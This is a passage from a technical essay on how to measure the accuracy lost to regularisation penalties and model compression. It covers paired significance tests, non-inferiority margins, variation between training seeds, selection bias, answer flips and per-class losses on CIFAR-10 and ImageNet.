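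Phrases such as "negligible" and "within noise" are harder to interpret because they imply a standard without stating it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. No tolerable loss had been set in advance for any of them. Ten came with no number, and six came with a number measured afterwards. These claims are about compression, but a claim that a smoothness penalty does not reduce accuracy needs the same kind of evidence.

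### How small a loss can a test detect?

Suppose a reference model and a penalised model answer the same 1,000 questions. On 950 of them, both are right or both are wrong. The other 50 are *flips*, where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the reference model is right on 27 of the flips and the penalised model is right on 23, the accuracy cost is 0.4 percentage points.

Only the flips contribute to the measured difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) that if the two models are equally accurate, the variance of the measured difference is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. Here the standard error is √(0.05/1,000), or 0.71 points, and the 95% interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.4 points, so the measured cost of 0.4 points is compatible with anything from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 1.8. Even if the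 two scores were identical, the interval would include a loss of more than one point, so this test cannot establish that the cost is below one point.

If we ignore the pairing and treat the two models' scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval widens to ±3.5 points when both models are about 80% accurate. Readers have to use this wider interval when a paper reports only the two accuracies, because the narrower one requires the flip rate.

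McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the flips, the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With 50 flips on 1,000 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a loss only if at least 32 flips go against the penalised model, which is a net loss of 14 questions, or 1.4 points. If the true loss is one point, the test misses it more than half the time.

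A non-significant result is weak evidence that a penalty does not reduce accuracy. The 0.64-point loss in Basu's test, for example, is compatible with both no true loss and a true loss of two points.

### Setting a limit in advance

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The penalised model passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its accuracy loss is below that margin. An *equivalence test* also requires any gain to be smaller than the margin.

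The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate and the margin. The table gives the number at which a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of passing if the true accuracy loss is zero.

| Flip rate | 95% interval with 1,000 questions | Questions for a 2-point margin | Questions for a 1-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | ±0.9 points | 310 | 1,240 |
| 5% | ±1.4 points | 770 | 3,090 |
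| 10% | ±2.0 points | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 20% | ±2.8 points | 3,090 | 12,370 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A true accuracy cost of half the margin has the same effect, because it halves the gap between the true cost and the margin.

These figures come from a formula Singh uses to size equivalence tests for an 80% chance of success. The formula is correct for non-inferiority tests, but an equivalence test has to pass on both sides, so its chance of success at these sample sizes is only 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more questions.

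A harder benchmark can need fewer questions. In Singh's collection of compressed models, the typical flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which models score lower than on MMLU. At a two-point margin, the formula gives 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. Penalised models may need more questions because they often come from a separate training run, so they may disagree with the reference model more often than compressed models, which start from its parameters.

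Of the 11 claims in Singh's audit with enough information to assess, only one seemed to rest on too few questions for a two-point margin, but the papers hadn't adopted that margin or any other.

The right margin depends on the use. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends deriving it from a practical requirement and setting it before seeing the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points because 2,000 test items could not reliably detect a much smaller difference, and advises a smaller margin where mistakes are serious. If a margin is based only on what the test can detect, a loss within it may still be unacceptable in practice.

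If the margin is wide, a model can pass an equivalence test despite a real difference. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of ten points. All 12 models tested for equivalence passed, even though a paired test detected differences between the languages in four of them, the largest 4.8 points. For a diagnosis, even a two-point margin may be far too wide. At one hospital system in the study by Zech and colleagues, 1.2% of images showed pneumonia. A classifier that never reported pneumonia there would be only 1.2 points less accurate than a perfect one, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin despite missing every case.

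*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For 1,000 questions, a flip rate of 5% and identical scores, that margin is 1.2 points. "The accuracy cost is at most 1.2 points, with 95% confidence" is less impressive than "no loss of accuracy", but readers can compare it with their own limit.

### Variation between training runs

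All these intervals treat the two models as fixed, so they account for randomness in the choice of test questions but not in training. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the data, and therefore the final accuracy.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares two runs of one language-model design that differ only in the seed. The difference in their loss was still statistically significant, with a paired interval of 0.005 to 0.021. If one of the runs had included a penalty, a reader relying on the same test would have attributed the difference to the penalty.

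Training each version several times gives a more precise estimate of the accuracy cost. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs of each version give a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points for the accuracy cost. Five runs reduce it to ±0.7, and ten to ±0.5. A larger test set doesn't reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with a 5% flip rate, the choice of images contributes only ±0.4 points, so the number of training runs may well limit precision more than the size of the test set.

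In Rajput's main comparison of representations, the figures for adversarial training are averages over three seeds, while those for the other methods come from a single seed. The spread reported for adversarial training doesn't measure how much the other methods vary, so it isn't enough to calculate an interval for the difference between adversarial training and the other methods.

Repeating an evaluation does not show how another training run would turn out. Kübler and colleagues ran one unchanged language model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers flipped because of rounding errors. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within five points from three such reruns, but acknowledges that they are not independent samples and calls the result suggestive.

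### How selection hides a cost

A researcher who tries several penalty weights and reports the one with the best test accuracy will understate the cost. Suppose seven weights all have a true accuracy cost of 1.0 point, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The highest of the seven measured accuracies will on average be 0.95 points above the true accuracy, so the reported cost will average about 0.05 points.

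This happens in practice. Graehl tested seven alternative output layers, and the best result turned from a gain into a loss when the test was repeated. Graehl dealt with the problem by setting decision thresholds on development data and scoring the main results on separate test data. Each threshold was the middle of the range of settings that were not reliably worse than the best, which is less sensitive to noise than taking the best setting. The same procedure would work for a penalty weight.

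An under-trained reference model makes the accuracy cost of regularisation look smaller, even if the researcher doesn't select favourable results. Rajput's ordinary ResNet-18 scored almost six points below the 93.0% that Bunzel lists for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Measured against Bunzel's figure, the gain from virtual adversarial training shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.0, although the training recipes differ.

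Unequal tuning has a similar effect. If researchers try twenty learning rates for the penalised model but keep the default for the reference model, the difference in accuracy includes the benefit of the search.

### The same score from different answers

Two models can have equal accuracy and still get different questions right. Dutta and colleagues compared language models with compressed versions made by six methods, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would have raised the multiple-choice figures by another 20–40%.

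The flips between right and wrong answers nearly cancel, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that the gap in probability between the model's top two options is usually smaller when its answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In Llama-2-70B, one form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

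If the original model is right on 60 of every 100 questions, those rates mean that three correct answers become wrong and about five wrong answers change. If half of those wrong answers become correct, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, even though nearly six answers in a hundred have switched between right and wrong.

Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a model and a compressed version of it on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were equal, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

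Researchers disagree about whether flips matter when accuracy is stable. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips also wrote worse answers in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur in unchanged models, and that the flip rate is a poor guide to lost accuracy. In their tests, two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first showed no sign of lost accuracy while the second had clearly lost 0.8 points.

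A compressed model is meant to imitate the original, so every flip is a failure, whereas a smoothness penalty is meant to change the model's behaviour, at least when the nuisance is present. Flips on unaltered inputs are still useful to know about, for example to a hospital whose staff have learned which images the old classifier gets wrong. The natural baseline is the flip rate between two reference models trained with different seeds. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar practice for compressed models, in which researchers subtract the flips that restarts and other harmless changes would cause anyway.

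### Losses in a few classes

Average accuracy can also hide a large loss for one kind of input. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. Adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy by roughly eight points. The table gives results for the two classes with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training and the two with the highest.

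| Class | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Accuracy cost | Robust, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 points | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 points | 33.6% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 points | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 points | 59.2% |

The cat class loses about eight times as much clean accuracy as the ship class and gains less than a third as much robust accuracy. The classes have the same number of images, so a shortage of cat images doesn't explain the difference.

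Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two Gaussian classes of unequal spread. One class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the other at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and both are equally common. The most accurate single threshold is −0.34, which classifies 87.9% of the broad class and 95.2% of the narrow class correctly. An attack with radius 1 effectively moves the two centres closer together, so the most robust threshold is 0.24. With this threshold, average accuracy on clean inputs falls by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on the broad class falls by 6.8 points to 81.1%, while accuracy on the narrow class rises.

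Some later papers check whether results differ between classes. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and reports higher robust accuracy for both groups, so the easy classes do not account for the whole improvement. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure these differences without running attacks or retraining the model.

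A class can lose accuracy even when the average rises. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, which encourage a network to give the same answer for a whole picture and for part of it. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Weight decay also helped some classes and hurt others, although it shrinks a network's parameters and requires no assumption about what is irrelevant in an image.

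Balestriero and colleagues averaged over 20 training runs for each setting and tested each of the thousand classes separately. With that many classes, some would appear to lose accuracy by chance. For 26 classes, they rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped, at the 99% confidence level. Chance alone would produce at most about ten such rejections, so the effect is real, though limited to a small minority of classes.

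Much of the loss may come from the labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and also scored the networks with corrected labels, which accept several answers when an image shows several objects or fits several categories. Accuracy on the 50 most affected classes fell by 5% with the original labels but by only 1% with the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest under the strongest cropping.

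Part of that reduction would have appeared anyway, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes that had lost the most on the original labels, and chance had probably exaggerated those losses. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points. Their measure of loss also compares accuracy under the strongest cropping with the best accuracy at any strength, so it can never be negative.

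With the corrected labels, accuracy still fell by more than four points on 37 classes, compared with 83 classes with the original labels. One cause is that a tight crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel. Training on that crop with the label "car" teaches the network to call wheels cars. This lowers accuracy on the class "wheel", but the remedy is to crop cars less tightly. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore recommend counting how often the network wrongly predicts each class, in addition to measuring accuracy on that class. Adjusting the cropping of the classes responsible for the errors raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

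A class-level loss in accuracy can also appear later, on another task. Balestriero and colleagues reused their ImageNet networks to recognise plants and animals, training only a new final layer. For one species, a network trained without random crops reached 70% accuracy, while one trained with them reached 30%. Someone choosing between the two by average ImageNet accuracy would have picked the second.

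### What an informative report contains

Measuring the accuracy lost to a smoothness penalty starts with a reference model that differs only in the penalty and is trained on the same data, for the same time, with the same amount of tuning. If the penalty comes with extra data or altered inputs, such as Rajput's noisy copies, one reference model should be trained with them and another without.

The report should show clean accuracy and the intended benefit at several penalty weights or radii, including zero. Plotting these results lets readers choose their own compromise and see whether the reported setting lies on a flat part of the curve or just before a steep fall. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports such a sweep for two kinds of model trained on census data with paired seeds, at four attack strengths and five limits on the difference in positive predictions between groups.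 An intermediate limit roughly halved this difference, while both kinds of model remained more robust than they were with ordinary training.

Each point on the curve needs an interval that accounts for variation across both test items and training seeds. Graehl's interval for the loss from R-Drop, −0.8 to −0.2 points, is much more informative than the average of −0.5. Results for each class should appear beside the average, with the number of test items per class, so that readers can distinguish a real loss from chance errors on two or three images.

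The report should also state what the nuisance is and whether it is informative about the label, like traces of the hospital, or uninformative, like sensor grain. If it is informative, a test should include cases where it points to the right answer, such as when a user's suggestion is correct.

The main objection to testing several penalty weights is that it is expensive. Five weights and a reference, with five seeds each, take 30 training runs. This is routine for a small CIFAR-10 network, but for a large language model it may cost more than the rest of the project. A sweep on a smaller model shows the general shape of the curve of accuracy against penalty weight, but it cannot determine the right weight for the large model, because the same λ may be weak for one model and strong for another.

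Much of the missing information requires no extra training. Singh asks for a margin set in advance, a paired test, the flip rate, the number of test items needed and the answers to every item. Publishing the individual answers would let readers work out the flips, the paired interval and the results for each class. The evaluation can also use fewer questions. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions never flipped. The remaining questions still captured more than 85% of the flips caused by two forms of compression.

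For a large model, four training runs would be a reasonable minimum: two of the reference with different seeds, one at the chosen penalty weight λ and one at half that weight. The two reference runs give a rough idea of how much accuracy and individual answers vary by chance. The run at half weight helps test whether the penalty causes the drop in accuracy, because the drop from a weak penalty should fall to about a quarter when λ is halved. If the drop is the same in both penalised runs, it probably comes from something they share, such as further fine-tuning. Four runs are too few to establish a drop below one point unless accuracy varies very little between seeds, so the report should state the largest drop consistent with the data.
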